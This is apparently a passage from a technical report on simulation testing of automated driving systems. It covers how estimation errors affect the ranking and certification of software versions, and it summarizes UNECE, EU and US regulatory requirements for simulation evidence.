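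Errors in the simulator or the noise distribution matter less when testers only want to know which of two versions is safer. Suppose version A in the braking example plans to stop 5 m short of the obstacle and version B plans to stop 5.5 m short. The table shows their failure probabilities when the tester assumes a standard deviation of 1 m but the true value is 1.1 m.

| | Version A | Version B | Ratio of A to B |
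|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (1.0 m) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 15 |
| True value (1.1 m) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.6 |

Both estimates are too low by a factor of 10 to 15. B is clearly safer than A whether the tester compares the estimates or the true values, but if the target is 10⁻⁶, the tester would wrongly certify A.

Errors in the cost behave in the same way. If a simulator makes every impact speed 10 per cent too low, the squared speeds are 19 per cent too low, and so are the expected cost, the value at risk and the conditional value at risk of both versions. The two versions therefore stay in the same order. But if a certifier allows a conditional value at risk of up to 100 m²/s², a version with an estimate of 95 would pass even though its true value is 117.

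Testers can rank two versions more precisely by running both with the same noise trajectories. Suppose that version A crashes in 40 of 10,000 runs and version B in 30, and that both crash in 28 of those runs when they share the same noise. With separate noise for each version, the difference of 10 crashes would have a standard error of about 8.4. With shared noise, the standard error falls to about 3.7, because only the 14 runs in which exactly one version crashes contribute to it.

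Shared errors cancel only if they affect both versions similarly. For example, a version C might be insensitive to position errors but crash if its detector misses 20 images in a row. If the detector misses each image independently with a probability of 1 per cent, C's failure probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, and C looks far safer than A. If each miss instead makes the next one 90 per cent likely, the probability is about 0.0014, and C is far more dangerous than A. A ranking is therefore most reliable when the versions differ in small ways and fail for the same reasons.

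Tail estimates need the most care because they depend on the largest sensor errors, and testers have the least data on those. To check a ranking, testers can repeat the comparison under several plausible noise models and see whether the order holds. Certification requires evidence that at least one of those models is no more favourable than the real sensor.

### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

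On 24 June 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving systems. In *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), the lawyer Ben Gardner expects the regulation to help enable deployment in the UK and elsewhere. At the same session, UNECE also adopted UN Regulation No. 185, which covers passenger and goods vehicles, including heavy trucks (UNECE, 2026).

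UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing. They must also run a safety management system, monitor vehicles after deployment and present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the January draft did not prescribe a single, clear-cut performance metric. According to UNECE, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Under this approach, a manufacturer can use a failure probability or a tail cost as evidence, but neither is a universal pass mark.

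The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A proposed revision of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this benchmark, without presuming that any one approach is better. To support its case with a simulated failure probability, a manufacturer would need the corresponding figure for careful human drivers in the same scenario. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether human accident statistics can provide such thresholds. At its session of 16–20 November 2026, the forum is due to consider a further document, UNECE's *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document*, which covers test environments and the evidence that manufacturers should supply.

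UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must satisfy strict credibility criteria. In June, UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) called for manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For a sensor-noise test, manufacturers could state where the noise distribution comes from and which errors it leaves out, such as persistent misses or false detections. The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, published by UNECE, also has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

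*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The comparison covers only the conditions for which the system was designed. Manufacturers have to document their acceptance criteria and how they show compliance, and authorities assess validation results from virtual toolchains. Because the definition refers to overall risk, a low failure probability in one scenario is not enough to show that the risk is reasonable, and the manufacturer has to estimate total risk from the results for individual scenarios.

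The UN regulation does not automatically become law in the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for public comment on the draft, explains that each country in the underlying agreement is expected to begin incorporating some or all of an adopted regulation into its own rules. A country that decides it cannot do so must tell the UN forum why.

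The usefulness of a numerical target depends on how well the tests can be related to real driving. In a conference paper rather than a regulation, Gavin of the US Department of Transportation suggested requiring 425 tests with at most one failure, to demonstrate 85 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. Reliability here means the probability of completing 488,205 miles without a crash, the average distance per police-reported crash in 2010. The formula behind this target treats each test as 128,153 miles of driving, but the proposed tests are short exercises, such as driving into low sun or past a double-parked car. If the tests are treated as independent trials, one failure in 425 shows only that the vehicle fails fewer than about 1.1 per cent of such tests. To derive a crash rate, assessors would still need to know how often a vehicle meets each of those situations.
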